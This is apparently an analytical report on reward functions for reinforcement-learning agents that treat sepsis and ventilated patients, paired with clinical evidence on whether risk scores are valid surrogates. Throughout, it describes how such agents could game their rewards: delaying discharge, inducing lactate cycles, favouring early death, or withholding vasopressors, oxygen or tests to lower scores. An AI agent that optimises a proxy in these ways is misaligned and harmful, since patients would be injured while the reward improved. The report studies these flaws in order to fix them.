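Suppose an agent receives a reward of b for each step on which a patient stays stable, and B for discharging the patient. Keeping the patient stable forever gives a higher return than discharging them whenever b > (1 − γ)B, as with the repeatable reward beside the exit in Zhai and colleagues' Example 4.5. If B is 15, Raghu and colleagues' survival reward, and γ = 0.99, this happens whenever b is above 0.15.

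This can also happen with a finite stay. If the agent delays discharge by n steps, the return is b(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿB, which is greater than B under the same condition. The threshold for b is higher if the delay means losing the discharge reward. For example, if the record stopped after 18 steps and the agent received nothing more for a patient still in hospital, b would have to be above about 0.91.

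A published reward for ventilated patients comes close to this trap. It is described in *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model*, a supplement that appears to belong to Roggeveen, Hassouni and colleagues' *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (2024). The agent gets 3 points for each step on which the patient's PF ratio is above 300. This ratio is the oxygen pressure in arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled air, so a high value means the lungs are working well. The largest terminal reward is 300 points, for a patient who leaves intensive care within three days and later goes home.

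With γ = 0.99, the threshold for a terminal reward of 300 is exactly 3 points per step. The terminal reward is only 100 for a survivor who lived at home before admission, spent more than a week in intensive care and then moved to a nursing home, which lowers the threshold to 1 point per step. The supplement multiplies the intermediate reward by a weight between 0.25 and 8 to compare emphasis on short-term and long-term rewards. At the highest weight, the agent would receive 24 points per step.

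Two things limit the risk that the agent will learn to delay discharge. The formula refers to a finite horizon, and if all episodes have the same number of steps, the agent cannot gain extra steps by delaying discharge. An agent that sets a ventilator also has only indirect influence over when a patient leaves. Within those limits, settings that prolong a stable period on the ventilator could still have a higher return than settings that lead to an earlier discharge.

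For patients with a PF ratio below 300, the supplement also lists a penalty when the ratio rises by more than 20 per cent and a reward when it falls by that much, although a rise is an improvement. Its rewards for changes in dead space, the part of each breath that removes no carbon dioxide, look reversed too. The most likely explanation for both is that the program calculated changes as the old value minus the new one. A separate fault is that a death in intensive care after 28 days has a penalty of 200, while one between 7 and 28 days has a penalty of only 100.

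### Three formulas

As their designers describe them, the three rewards based on SOFA, NEWS2 and APACHE II do not have this trap, because none gives a positive reward for an unchanged score, but they have other problems.

| | SOFA and lactate | NEWS2 | APACHE II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | Raghu and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Kondrup and colleagues |
| Decisions | fluids and vasopressors | fluids and vasopressors | ventilator settings |
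| Reward at each step | depends mainly on changes in SOFA and lactate | minus the current score | change in the score |
| Reward for survival | +15 | 0 | +1 |
| Reward for death | −15 | −1 | −1 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 in Luo and colleagues' experiments | 0.99 | 0.75 |

The papers give the reward formulas and the reasons for choosing them. The totals below are this report's own calculations, which apply those formulas to hypothetical patients, without discounting unless a value of γ is given.

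### SOFA and lactate

Raghu and colleagues wanted the agent to receive a reward when a patient improved and a penalty when the patient got worse. They chose the SOFA score as a summary of organ failure, and lactate because it rises when tissues are short of oxygen. With a prime for the value after the step, their reward is

r = −0.025 × [1 if SOFA′ = SOFA and SOFA′ > 0, otherwise 0] − 0.125 × (SOFA′ − SOFA) − 2 × tanh(lactate′ − lactate).

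Raghu and colleagues applied the function tanh to the change in lactate because the largest changes were much bigger than the average change. Tanh is nearly linear for small changes and levels off at 1 and −1 for large ones. With their weighting, this limits the lactate part of the reward to 2 points per step in either direction. They tried several sets of weights, and chose the form and size of the reward at each step so that it would not outweigh the final outcome.

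Although Luo and colleagues call this the SOFA reward, it depends mostly on lactate. A rise of 1 mmol/L in lactate lowers the reward by 1.52, while a rise of one point in SOFA lowers it by 0.125. That rise in lactate therefore lowers the reward as much as a rise of about 12 points in SOFA, which is half the scale.

The formula also differs from its description. Raghu and colleagues write that an effective reward should penalise high SOFA scores, but a patient who stays at 20 receives the same penalty of 0.025 per step as one who stays at 1. A patient who alternates between 10 and 11 avoids this penalty. This hardly matters in practice, because the penalty for 17 steps without change totals only 0.425.

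The rewards for changes in SOFA are unlikely to outweigh the reward for survival either. Over an episode, they add up to 0.125 times the first score minus the last. Lowering the final score by 10 points therefore adds 1.25 to the total reward. The rewards for survival and death differ by 30, so the agent would gain as much by raising the chance of survival by about 4 percentage points.

The lactate part is a bigger problem because tanh treats one large change differently from several small ones. These are the total lactate rewards for four imaginary patients:

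| Lactate (mmol/L) | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 2 to 6 in one step, then falls by 1 in each of four steps | −2.00, then 4 × 1.52 | +4.09 |
| Rises from 2 to 6 by 1 in each of four steps, then falls to 2 in one step | 4 × −1.52, then +2.00 | −4.09 |
| Falls from 12 to 2 in two equal steps | 2 × 2.00 | +4.00 |
| Falls from 12 to 2 in ten equal steps | 10 × 1.52 | +15.23 |

The first two patients end where they started, yet one earns about 4 points and the other loses about 4. An agent that could cause the first pattern repeatedly could keep collecting reward, like the circling bicycle. Three cycles fit into an 18-step record and would earn about 12 points.

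The last two patients show a more realistic fault. Both recover from the same high lactate level, but the one who takes forty hours earns 11 points more than the one who takes eight. The agent would gain as much by raising a patient's chance of survival by 37 percentage points. The formula rewards slow clearance more, even though Luo and colleagues justify using lactate by citing a 2004 study by Nguyen and co-authors that associated early clearance with better outcomes.

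Limiting the reward at each step also doesn't always keep the total below the terminal reward, as with the patient who earns 15.23. A reward proportional to the change in lactate, with a smaller weight, would have given both recovering patients the same total before discounting.

An agent would find it hard to learn the full cycle from hospital records, because it would need a dose that reliably caused a sharp rise in lactate, and doctors do not try to cause one. The records do contain sudden rises, but often because the illness got worse, whatever the dose. Choosing slow recovery over fast recovery is easier, because the agent only has to favour recorded doses that tended to precede slower falls in lactate. How much it can gain this way depends on how much the dose affects the speed of recovery.

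An agent trained on a simulated patient can try sequences of doses that no doctor has given. Raghu, Komorowski and Singh (2018), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, used a reward based on the 2017 formula but trained a neural network to predict how a patient's measurements would change after each dose. Their agent practised on predicted courses of illness ten steps long, enough for two of the lactate cycles above. It could exploit mistakes in the predictions, which became less accurate over longer periods. To keep the agent close to normal practice, they started with a copy of the doctors' policy and changed it only in small steps.

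Missing information in hospital records can also mislead an agent. The policy from Raghu and colleagues' 2017 paper gave lower doses to the sickest patients. Riachi and colleagues report Gottesman and co-authors' explanation that doctors treat severe sepsis aggressively, so the agent sees low rewards after aggressive treatment but never sees what happens without it. Raghu and colleagues themselves attributed the lower doses to the small number of such patients in the data.

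Gottesman and co-authors attribute the low rewards to a penalty on high SOFA scores. Since the printed formula has almost no such penalty, the −15 for death probably contributed more. If so, removing SOFA from the reward would not have solved the problem. This example is therefore weak evidence that an agent exploited the formula, but good evidence that gaps in the records can make a poor treatment look safe.

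Sukovic and Radanovic (2024) kept the same general form in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, again using rewards of 15 and −15 for the outcome and basing the intermediate rewards on SOFA. They evaluated the resulting policies using only a terminal reward of 1 or −1, so a policy could not score well merely by improving SOFA scores.

In *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave SOFA more weight because they wanted to improve patients' condition in the first 24 hours. They divided this period into two-hour steps. At each step, the agent loses 0.1 times the current SOFA score, plus 1 point for every point the score rises. The terminal reward is 25 for survival and −25 for death. Their lactate term, as printed, subtracts a value from itself, so it is always zero. This is presumably a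 misprint, since they describe the reward as a combination of SOFA and lactate.

The new term makes this partly a level reward. A patient who stayed at the maximum score of 24 for all 12 steps would lose 28.8 points, less than the 50-point difference between survival and death, so survival always has the higher return for a patient whose score stays the same. But if the patient is going to die anyway, an earlier death has a higher return than a later one. At a SOFA score of 15, every additional twelve hours of life lowers the return by 9 points.

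### NEWS2

Luo and colleagues offer their NEWS2 reward as a simpler alternative. They rescale the score to between 0 and 1, subtract it at every step, and subtract another 1 if the patient dies. They describe the rescaled score as representing the probability of death, so both parts of the reward concern mortality and no weights need adjusting. They also cite clinical studies suggesting that NEWS2 may have advantages over SOFA in managing sepsis.

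The reward can favor early death over survival because the agent loses points at every step but is penalized for death only once. Take a patient with a constant score of 7 out of 20, or 0.35 after rescaling. Death at the first step gives a return of −0.35 − 1 = −1.35, while survival through all 18 steps gives 18 × −0.35 = −6.30. With γ = 0.99, the return for survival is −5.79, still far below the return for immediate death.

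At this score, the penalty for death equals the penalty for less than twelve hours of life. The problem also affects patients who are less sick. With γ = 0.99, surviving the remaining 17 steps has a higher return than dying at the first step only if the patient's score stays below about 1.3. At a constant score of 2, for which the Royal College of Physicians recommends no more than an assessment by a nurse, dying at the first step has the higher return.

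Luo and colleagues' data confirm that the scale is wrong. The worst possible return for a patient who dies at the first step is −2, from a maximum score followed by death. In the test data, the average return under the doctors' recorded treatment was −4.39, which is lower than any patient could get by dying at the first step.

The penalty resembles the reward of −1 per step that Vasan and colleagues used successfully with robots. Their robots could end an episode early only by reaching the target, so the penalty encouraged them to get there quickly. An intensive care record can end early because the patient has recovered or died, and this formula favors both.

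Even if a rescaled score of 0.35 were the patient's true probability of dying, subtracting it at each of 18 steps would count the same risk repeatedly, for a total penalty equivalent to 6.3 deaths. Small changes in the score also add up. With γ = 0.99, keeping one patient's NEWS2 a point lower throughout an 18-step, three-day record is worth 0.83 to the agent, almost as much as preventing another patient's death at the last step, which is worth 0.84.

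An agent could learn to exploit this formula from records more easily than it could learn the lactate cycle, because early deaths are already in the data and it would not have to discover an unusual sequence of doses. Among patients with persistently high scores, doses that preceded an early death can have higher estimated values than doses that preceded a long and difficult survival. Offline algorithms that stay close to the doctors' decisions limit how far the agent can act on these estimates, but they do not correct the ranking of the recorded doses.

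The harm depends on how often death shortens the record. If a patient dies a week after the last recorded step, the agent loses 1 point at the end of a record of normal length and gains nothing from the death. In Raghu and colleagues' data, which come from the same database, patients who died did not have shorter stays on average (58.8 hours in intensive care, compared with 57.6 for survivors). The fault would mainly affect states from which patients tended to die within the first day or two, where the choice of treatment may matter most.

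### Changes in APACHE II

Kondrup and colleagues wanted an intermediate reward that would work in many areas of medicine without much specialist knowledge. They used the change in APACHE II rather than its level so that the reward would reflect how a patient was developing, not just how ill the patient was. The original score includes the fraction of oxygen in the air a patient receives, which the agent controls. They left this out, along with breathing rate, to avoid rewarding the agent for its own settings. Otherwise, the agent might have favoured normal values even for patients who temporarily needed more oxygen. They also left out the share of red cells in the blood because too many values were missing.

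If A is the modified score before a step and A′ the score after it, the printed reward for every step but the last is

r = (A′ − A) / (maximum score − minimum score).

*Deep Conservative Reinforcement Learning for Personalization of Mechanical Ventilation Treatment*, an earlier paper on the same agent by Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues, explains that a higher APACHE II score means a sicker patient. The formula printed in both the preprint and the published conference paper therefore gives a positive reward when a patient gets worse.

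According to the conference paper's abstract, the reward encourages continuous improvement, so the authors clearly intended the opposite of the printed formula. The minus sign is more likely missing from the text than from the reward used in training, but neither version of the paper confirms this. If the agent did train with the printed sign, it could easily have learned to favor settings after which patients get worse, because the records contain many of them. Anyone who reuses the formula should add the minus sign.

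Even when the reward has the right sign, the discount factor causes a problem by shrinking distant rewards. Kondrup and colleagues tested five values between 0.25 and 0.99 and chose 0.75. Their stated aim was to maximise survival at 90 days, and their episodes last up to 72 hours, or 18 four-hour steps. With γ = 0.75, a survival reward 17 steps away is discounted to 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.0075. At the start of a full-length episode, the difference in value between certain survival and certain death is only about 0.015.

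The modified score keeps eight measurements worth up to 4 points each and a coma scale worth up to 12, so its range is about 44 points. An immediate one-point improvement adds 1/44, or 0.023, to the reward, so at the start of the episode it counts for more than whether the patient survives.

The low discount factor also makes temporary improvements attractive, because the formula does not include γ in the difference between two scores. If a patient improves by six points at once, losing the whole gain ten steps later cancels only about 6 per cent of the reward, compared with 90 per cent when γ is 0.99. With the low discount factor, this temporary improvement is worth 0.13, more than the 0.11 difference between survival and death ten steps ahead.

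It is unclear whether Kondrup and colleagues evaluated their policies with the discount factor they used in training, γ = 0.75. They report an average return of about 0.5 for the doctors' decisions, counting only the terminal reward. With γ = 0.75, an average that high would require most episodes to be very short. They may have used a value closer to 1 for the evaluation, which would have given survival much more weight than it had in training.

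An agent could plausibly gain from short-term improvement through its choice of ventilator settings. Larger breaths remove more carbon dioxide, which can quickly bring acidic blood closer to normal and so lower the score. They can also injure the lungs, and Kondrup and colleagues cite research associating very large breaths with higher mortality. The agent would be rewarded for better blood acidity within a step or two, while a death from lung injury might come much later and hardly count.

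The records contain enough variation in breath size for an agent to learn this, although very large breaths are rare. Kondrup and colleagues used an algorithm that lowers the estimated value of rare actions, so the agent is less likely to choose the most extreme settings. Their trained agent mostly chose breaths within the usual range, so there is no sign that it exploited the score in this way. A preference for moderately larger breaths would be harder to detect because doctors choose them too.

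### Why the best policy can change

Riachi and colleagues noted in 2021 that Raghu and colleagues' reward does not have the potential-based form, so the best policy under it may not be the best for survival. Without discounting, potential-based rewards add up to zero whenever a patient returns to the starting state, but the rewards from the lactate term add up to 4.09 in the first example above.

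The same objection applies to the other two formulas. The NEWS2 reward subtracts points even if the patient's state never changes, and the APACHE II reward leaves out γ even though γ is far from 1. A reward without the guarantee can still lead to good treatment if the decisions that improve the score also improve survival. But a designer has to show that they do, and none of the three papers proves this for its formula.

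Riachi and colleagues raise the same objection to Peng and co-authors' 2018 reward, which uses a predicted probability of death instead of a standard score. The reward is roughly the fall in the log-odds of death, where the odds are the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving. Lowering a patient's risk from 50 to 20 per cent gives a reward of 1.39, and lowering it from 2 to 0.5 per cent gives 1.40. These rewards are almost equal, although the first change would prevent 30 deaths among 100 such patients and the second would prevent only one or two.

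The prediction also depends on how doctors treated the patients in the records. Suppose a group of patients usually survived because doctors gave them a drug promptly. The model would predict a low risk for them, and an agent could earn a reward for moving a patient into this group even if it then withheld the drug. A potential-based reward could use the same inaccurate prediction without changing the best policy.

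Rewards based on measured values have another weakness if the agent also decides what to measure. Riachi and colleagues warn that an agent might stop ordering blood tests to avoid evidence that an infection is getting worse. They also describe work by Cheng and co-authors (2019), who trained an agent to order laboratory tests and penalized it for increases in SOFA. Ordering a test does not directly change a patient's SOFA score, but doctors may test the sickest patients more often, so the records could make frequent testing look harmful when it was only a sign of severe illness.

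## Clinical studies of whether a better score means a better outcome

A designer who rewards an agent for lowering a risk score assumes that treatments that lower the score also save lives. Most clinical studies of the scores support only the weaker claims that patients with high scores die more often, or that patients whose scores fall tend to survive. Both claims can be true of a score that makes a poor reward. Paracetamol, for example, lowers a fever and therefore the NEWS2 score, but doesn't treat the infection causing the fever.

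### Scores as predictors of death

There is strong evidence that high scores predict death. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranzani and colleagues found that scores from the first day in intensive care had an AUROC of 0.79 for SOFA-2 and 0.77 for the original SOFA. The odds of dying in intensive care were about 1.4 times as high for each extra point on SOFA-2.

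NEWS2 predicts death well over a shorter period. *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score* covers 251,266 admissions to five British hospitals. Among patients at risk of respiratory failure in which carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, NEWS2 had an AUROC of 0.86 for death within 24 hours, slightly below the 0.88 of the version it replaced.

Changes in a score also predict death, but the evidence is weaker for changes over the short periods that a reward would cover. *The early change of SOFA score as a prognostic marker* followed 448 patients with sepsis, scoring them on days 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 14 and 28. The earliest change that predicted death was the one from day 1 to day 7, with an AUROC of 0.84. Patients whose score had fallen by less than a quarter had about 15 times the odds of dying. Only about 100 of the patients died, so the study could have missed a weaker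 association on earlier days. Even so, day 7 is well beyond the period covered by the sepsis task, where the records stop 48 hours after onset and the agent receives a reward every four hours.

### What a valid surrogate requires

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters to the patient. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the standard definition in 1989. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, he required that a test for a treatment effect on the surrogate also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* gives four conditions that researchers use to check this:

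- the treatment improves the true outcome;
- the treatment improves the surrogate;
- the surrogate and the true outcome are correlated;
- after adjustment for the surrogate, the treatment has no significant remaining effect on the true outcome.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. It means that the treatment must act on the outcome entirely through whatever the surrogate measures. Suppose two drugs each raise the number of patients with a low risk score from 50 in every hundred to 80:

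| | Deaths among patients with a low score | Deaths among patients with a high score | Total deaths per hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 5 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 25 |
| Drug A | 8 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 16 |
| Drug B | 16 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 26 |

A patient with a low score has a 10 per cent risk of dying with or without drug A, so the score accounts for the drug's whole benefit. Drug B has a side effect that adds 10 percentage points to everyone's risk. Patients with low scores still do better than those with high scores, so the score remains a good predictor, but overall the drug causes one more death per hundred patients. A reward based on the score alone would be the same for both drugs.

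Prentice's conditions concern one treatment at a time. An agent in the sepsis task chooses among 25 dose combinations at up to 18 steps, so the score would have to capture the effects of every course of treatment the agent might choose.

Few surrogates could pass such a test even for one drug. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use. A surrogate can also pass too easily, because a trial may be too small to detect a remaining effect. A more practical test is to collect many trials and see whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also prevented the most deaths.

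### A surrogate that improved while more patients died

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the standard warning about surrogates. Its surrogate was the number of premature heartbeats after a heart attack, and the trial tested whether suppressing these beats with drugs would prevent sudden death. It enrolled people with at least six premature beats an hour. Patients were assigned to a drug or a placebo only after a drug had been shown to suppress their premature beats, so treatment could improve the surrogate in everyone compared.

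The investigators stopped giving patients two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many were dying. According to NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs (8.3 per cent) died within an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). This is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Because the drugs suppressed premature beats, an agent rewarded for each hour without such beats would have learned to prescribe them.

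CAST shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often. The trial also covered only one group of patients, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since applied its result too widely, to heart conditions it never studied. Favourable results call for the same caution, since a surrogate that works for one treatment and disease may fail for others.

Sometimes a treatment improves the surrogate but has no visible effect on deaths. *Is HbA1c a valid surrogate for mortality in type 2 diabetes* combined 205 trials of diabetes treatments. The experimental treatments lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose, by about half a percentage point relative to the control groups but did not, on average, reduce deaths. The trials lasted 41 weeks on average and included only 361 deaths, so they could easily have missed a modest or delayed benefit.

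### Trials that measured both SOFA and deaths

The best evidence on SOFA comes from *SOFA and mortality endpoints in randomized controlled trials*, by de Grooth, Geenen and colleagues (2017). They found 87 usable intensive care trials that reported both SOFA scores and deaths. For each trial, they calculated how much the treatment changed the average SOFA score, in standard deviations, and how much it changed the odds of death. They then fitted a line through the results (meta-regression). A slope of zero would mean that a treatment's effect on SOFA does not predict its effect on mortality.

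| SOFA measure | Trials | Slope (95% confidence interval) | Variation in mortality effects explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 87 | 0.49 (0.17 to 0.82) | 9% |
| Score on a fixed day | 58 | 0.35 (−0.04 to 0.75) | 3% |
| Change since the start | 25 | 0.70 (0.26 to 1.14) | 32% |

Many of the trials that used the SOFA score on a fixed day had conflicting results, with a better score but more deaths, or the reverse. Conflicts were less common among trials that used the change in SOFA, and the remaining scatter in those trials was no larger than chance would produce. This makes SOFA better supported than many surrogates. But the trials were small, with a median of 64 patients, and small trials are poor at revealing disagreement beyond chance.

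The regression by De Grooth and colleagues implies an odds ratio for death of about 1.3 for a one-point difference in the change in SOFA, not 2 as they state. Its slope of 0.70 gives an odds ratio of about 2 per standard deviation, and they give the standard deviation of the change as 2.64 points. If 28 per cent of a control group died, as was typical in these trials, a one-point improvement would go with a mortality of about 23 per cent, compared with 16 per cent if the odds ratio were 2. They also consider a true effect of more than one point unrealistic for the treatments in these trials.

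The trial evidence gives some support to rewarding changes in SOFA but leaves level rewards almost untested. If an agent receives the fall in SOFA at every step, its undiscounted total is the first score minus the last, which is the measure that did best in the meta-regression. If the reward is instead based on the level of the score at every step, the total depends on the average score over the stay. Only three of the 87 trials reported that average, too few to analyse.

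The contrast between 32 and 3 per cent is puzzling, though. In a randomised trial, the groups should start with about the same score, so the difference between their day-7 scores should be close to the difference between their changes in score. *Enteral citrulline supplementation versus placebo on SOFA score on day 7* used the day-7 score as its main endpoint for this reason. Small trials can start with unequal groups by chance, but when de Grooth and colleagues adjusted for the starting scores, the fixed-day results did not improve. Part of the contrast may arise because different trials reported different measures. The confidence intervals for the two slopes also overlap widely.

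Even the better result comes from a different situation than an agent's. The trials compared one drug, device or care plan with another and measured the change in SOFA over days. None of them adjusted doses every four hours to lower the score. Pan and colleagues' experiments showed that a proxy can track the true reward across ordinary behaviour but stop tracking it when an agent optimises the proxy. This problem would seldom appear in trials of treatments that people chose for reasons other than lowering the score.

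No later meta-regression seems to have updated these figures, although SOFA has become more common as an endpoint. According to *The SOFA score*, the European Medicines Agency accepts a change in SOFA, in exploratory sepsis trials, as a sign that a treatment works. This endorsement is limited, because larger trials that count deaths can follow an exploratory one. Many late-stage trials in critical care find no difference between treatments, and Verghis, Blackwood and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* that this is because the surrogates in earlier trials were poor guides.

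Trials that use SOFA also have to decide how to score patients who die. In CITRIS-ALI, a trial of vitamin C for patients with sepsis and lung injury, fewer patients died in the vitamin C group, but the change in SOFA showed no apparent benefit. The analysis left out patients once they had died. If the sickest patients in the placebo group died, leaving them out would have made that group's average score look better than it should. *Standard versus double dosing of beta-lactam antibiotics in critically ill patients*, a protocol for a newer trial, avoids this by assigning 24 points for death and 0 for discharge from intensive care. A reward function can have the same fault if it lacks a similar rule or a large enough penalty for death, as with the NEWS2 reward that favours an early death over a long illness.

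### NEWS2 and APACHE II

Most research on NEWS2 has examined whether hospitals do better when staff use it as an alarm. Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, reviewed 20 studies of this question. They could combine the results on deaths in hospital from eleven of them, and found that using either version of the score was associated with 21 per cent lower odds of death. They rated the certainty of this evidence as low. Seventeen of the 20 studies compared a hospital before and after it introduced the score, so other improvements over the same period could explain the result.

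If the benefit is real, it comes from nurses and doctors reaching deteriorating patients sooner, so it does not show that a treatment that lowers NEWS2 will prevent deaths. There seem to be no trial data that test NEWS2 as a surrogate the way the meta-regression tested SOFA.

The SOFA results do not carry over to APACHE II either. The version of APACHE II in Kondrup and colleagues' reward includes measurements that SOFA lacks, such as temperature, sodium and potassium. A treatment could correct these without changing the SOFA score, so APACHE II needs its own trial evidence.

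### Treatments that count towards the score

A risk score can also change because of what doctors do, even when the patient's illness stays the same. In SOFA this happens most directly in the points for circulation. A patient without vasopressors scores 0 or 1, depending on whether mean arterial pressure, the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, is above or below 70 mmHg. All the higher scores depend on drugs. These are the points under the original score and SOFA-2, using norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, as the example:

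| Patient | Original SOFA | SOFA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure above 70, no drug | 0 | 0 |
| Pressure below 70, no drug | 1 | 1 |
| Norepinephrine at 0.05 µg/kg/min | 3 | 2 |
| Norepinephrine at 0.15 µg/kg/min | 4 | 2 |
| Norepinephrine at 0.3 µg/kg/min | 4 | 3 |
| Norepinephrine at 0.5 µg/kg/min | 4 | 4 |

Suppose a patient needs 0.15 µg/kg/min of the drug to keep the pressure at 72. If the agent stops the drug and the pressure falls to 55, the circulation score improves from 4 to 1, although the patient is in danger. Kidney failure may later raise the total again, but a score that covers only the current four-hour window improves at once. The usual daily score is harder to exploit because it uses the worst value from the past 24 hours.

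Counting the vasopressor dose makes sense in the setting for which clinicians designed the score. Doctors usually adjust vasopressors to reach a target blood pressure, so a high dose means that the patient's circulation needs a lot of support. *The SOFA score* notes that when a trial sets the same pressure target for both groups, a difference in dose reflects a difference in need. This reasoning fails when an agent chooses the dose and its reward depends on the score, because the dose then reflects the agent's policy as well as the patient's need.

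Drugs that a score leaves out cause the opposite problem. The original SOFA does not count vasopressin, which doctors add to reduce the amount of norepinephrine a patient needs. The score can then fall even though the patient needs just as much support, so *The SOFA score* recommends converting vasopressin to an equivalent norepinephrine dose. Similarly, a platelet transfusion can lower the points for blood clotting, and dialysis can lower the points for kidney function by removing creatinine.

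NEWS2 and APACHE II score blood pressure without accounting for the drugs that maintain it, so a vasopressor lowers these scores if it brings the pressure back to normal. In NEWS2, a systolic pressure of 88 scores 3 points and one of 112 scores none. Starting a low dose of norepinephrine could therefore lower a patient's NEWS2 by 3 points and raise the original SOFA by 2. In the sepsis task, the NEWS2 reward would favour this dose and the SOFA part of Raghu and colleagues' reward would penalise it, before either agent had learned whether the dose helped the patient survive.

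NEWS2 counts one treatment, supplemental oxygen, which adds 2 points. A patient with a saturation of 96 per cent on oxygen scores 2 points for oxygen and saturation together. If staff remove the oxygen and the saturation falls to 94 per cent, the patient scores only 1. An agent that controls oxygen could therefore lower the score by removing it, even though the saturation falls, but an agent that chooses only fluids and vasopressors could not.

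### What SOFA-2 changes

The 2025 revision, SOFA-2, still counts treatment toward the score and includes more kinds of it. The additions include more vasopressors, high-flow oxygen, dialysis, treatment for delirium, and machines that take over the work of the heart or lungs (Lobo, Roepke and colleagues, 2025, *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*). SOFA-2 therefore better describes how much support a patient receives in a modern unit, but it also gives an agent more ways to change the score.

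The new vasopressor cut-offs have mixed effects. Starting a low dose adds fewer points than before, so the agent has less reason to avoid starting treatment. But the original score reached its maximum just above 0.1 µg/kg/min, whereas SOFA-2 keeps rising until the dose passes 0.4. More of the dose levels in the sepsis task therefore have different scores, and reducing a high dose can now earn a reward when before it earned none.

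SOFA-2 also contains a scale based on blood pressure alone, on which a pressure of 55 scores 2 points and one below 40 scores 4. Ranzani and colleagues reserve this scale for patients who cannot have vasopressors because the hospital has none or because doctors have set a limit on treatment. A patient who could have had a vasopressor but didn't get one scores 1 point at either pressure.

The points for breathing have a similar rule. A patient with very poor oxygenation can score 4 while on a ventilator, but at most 2 without advanced breathing support, unless that support is unavailable or ruled out. An agent could therefore keep the score down by leaving a patient without support.

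The kidney points are harder to exploit. Patients score 4 if they are on dialysis for kidney failure or meet the criteria for it, even if doctors have decided to wait. Delaying necessary dialysis therefore does not lower the score. Starting it early can still raise the score, and *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* notes that the decision to start may vary between hospitals.

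If a value is missing after the first day, SOFA-2 reuses the last one, on the reasoning that staff who don't repeat a test probably consider the patient stable. This gives agents that order tests the incentive Riachi and colleagues warned about, to avoid tests that could show a patient getting worse.

None of this is a fault in SOFA-2 as a description of organ failure. Ranzani and colleagues showed that it predicts deaths in intensive care. They based its cut-offs on the first day and noted that others might suit later days better. They did not test whether treatments that lower the new score save lives. The meta-regression covers only the original version, so trials will have to establish that link again for SOFA-2.

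### Scores built from treated patients

Even a score that leaves out treatment can mislead about the effects of treatment, because it was built from the records of treated patients. The best-known example, which Caruana and co-authors described in 2015, comes from a 1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. A model trained on hospital records learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

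The pattern was real, because hospitals tended to send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their risk below that of other pneumonia patients. But the project was meant to help decide which patients could safely stay at home. Doctors who followed the model would have withheld the care that kept the asthma patients' risk low. The researchers decided against using their most accurate model, a neural network, partly because they could not tell what other patterns like this it had learned.

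A reward based on this model would be the same whether or not the agent sent the patient to intensive care, because the model includes the patient's asthma but not the treatment. Peng and co-authors' reward, which also uses a predicted risk of death, has the same weakness.

If doctors treat a dangerous abnormality very effectively, few patients with it die, and a statistical model fitted to deaths will suggest too low a score for it. The original SOFA is less exposed to this problem because experts chose its points by consensus. For SOFA-2, Ranzani and colleagues also compared the proposed cut-offs with those from statistical models of deaths in intensive care. The experts gave clinical meaning priority over prediction when the two conflicted, which offers some protection.

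*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) proves that checking a model's accuracy again after doctors start using it may not reveal the harm it causes. Suppose a model gives one group of patients a high risk of death, and doctors respond by withholding a treatment that would have helped them. More patients in the group then die, so the model separates survivors from non-survivors at least as well as before. A risk score could likewise keep a high AUROC while an agent trained on it made treatment worse.

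## Experiments in patient simulators

An agent trained on a risk score may learn to improve the score without helping the patient. Researchers can seldom detect this from hospital records, because no doctor has treated patients the way the agent recommends. In a simulator, they can let the agent treat thousands of patients and count how many recover. But the count is only as reliable as the simulator. A simulator in which patients recover whenever their temperature falls, for example, would wrongly count paracetamol as a cure for infection.

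### Glucose risk as a reward

Some of the most credible simulators are for type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the body cannot make insulin. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, which causes chronic complications, and too much can lower it enough to cause coma or death.

Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, trained agents to run an insulin pump. Every five minutes, the agent chose a dose based on the past four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, with no data on when the patient had eaten. The 30 virtual patients came from an open-source version of a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials.

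The reward at each step was minus a risk function that Magni and co-authors published in 2007. The function should equal 25 at glucose levels of both 70 and 280 mg/dL, but the equation that Fox and colleagues print gives about 553 at 70. Moving a bracket and changing the first constant from 3.35506 to 3.5506 produces both stated values:

risk(b) = 10 × [3.5506 × ((ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

Here b is the glucose level in mg/dL. Some examples:

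| Glucose (mg/dL) | 50 | 70 | 139 | 180 | 280 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 56 | 25 | 0 | 3.5 | 25 | 56 |

A fall in glucose from 70 to 50 adds as much risk as a rise from 280 to 400. The risk function is steeper on the low side because low glucose can become dangerous quickly.

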